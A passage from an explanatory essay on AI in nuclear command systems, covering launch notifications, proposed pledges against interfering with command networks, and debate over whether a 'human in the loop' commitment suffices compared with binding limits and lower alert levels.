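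Governments can verify launch notifications without inspectors, since satellites can confirm within minutes whether a launch matches its notice. But a notice may not reach the people who need it within the receiving government. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. An automated system could raise a similar false alarm if nobody entered the notice into it. Software should not simply ignore announced launches either, because an attacker could announce a test to hide the first missile of an attack.

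### Promises not to attack command networks

A promise not to interfere with command networks would address the fear that makes automation attractive, which is that someone could cut leaders' links to their forces. Leaders who believed the promise would have less reason to prepare a launch that did not need those links.

Some agreements are partial precedents for a promise not to interfere with nuclear command networks. From 1972, American and Soviet arms control agreements prohibited interference with the satellites and other sensors that each side used to check compliance. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, but that agreement leaves out command posts. The superpowers' promise had the advantage that each side needed its own satellites and could usually notice if they stopped working. An intrusion into a command network could be harder to notice,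 because the intruder might do nothing for years.

Governments would also be most tempted to break such a promise in the kind of crisis they made it for. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with a secret way into the enemy's command system used it in the second crisis, and many players thought this was less escalatory than the alternatives. A pledge might at least change that belief, because governments would have declared in advance that they consider such attacks exceptionally dangerous.

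Governments would also have to decide whether the promise covers spying, which a victim can easily mistake for preparation to attack. Banning every intrusion would be clearer, but none of the United States, Russia and China would easily believe that its rivals had stopped spying on its nuclear forces. A ban on destructive attacks alone is more realistic, and it would deter a government mainly by making clear how the victim would interpret such an attack.

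### Whether reassurance is enough

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, calls the "human in the loop" principle "necessary" but "insufficient" in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He notes that it has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account, and that nuclear states have not held sustained talks on how they would apply it. A pledge might make matters worse if governments use it to answer every question about AI in their command systems. They could promise that a person will always order any launch while software takes over more of the work that person relies on to decide when to do so.

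Perry World House accepts part of this criticism. It says governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, though they have not formally renounced one, and that public discussion too often starts from that case. It still sees more room for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons than in many other areas of either field. SIPRI's researchers favour concrete, easily achievable goals because such goals would keep governments talking while the harder definitions remain unsettled.

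The supporters are right that a measure can be useful without restricting anything. A launch notification, for example, doesn't limit any weapons but can prevent a false alarm. Kimball's objection is stronger against policy statements and testing standards, because a government can publish them and then ignore them. Their value depends largely on whether the government's own officials take them seriously.

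Kimball proposes measures that would restrict governments more. He wants the major nuclear states to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such talks could cover only general principles, as American officials did when they told Moscow about the locks on warheads. He also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. India has sponsored a UN resolution against hair-trigger alerts since 1998.

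Lower alert levels would strengthen human control more than another declaration would, because leaders would have more time to decide against a launch. They would also be easier to check. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could confirm this at the missile bases without entering a command post, as they confirmed warhead numbers under New START before it expired. But a state that fears a surprise attack would have to accept that it could not launch its weapons immediately, and none of the three leaders at Shenzhen offered to accept this.
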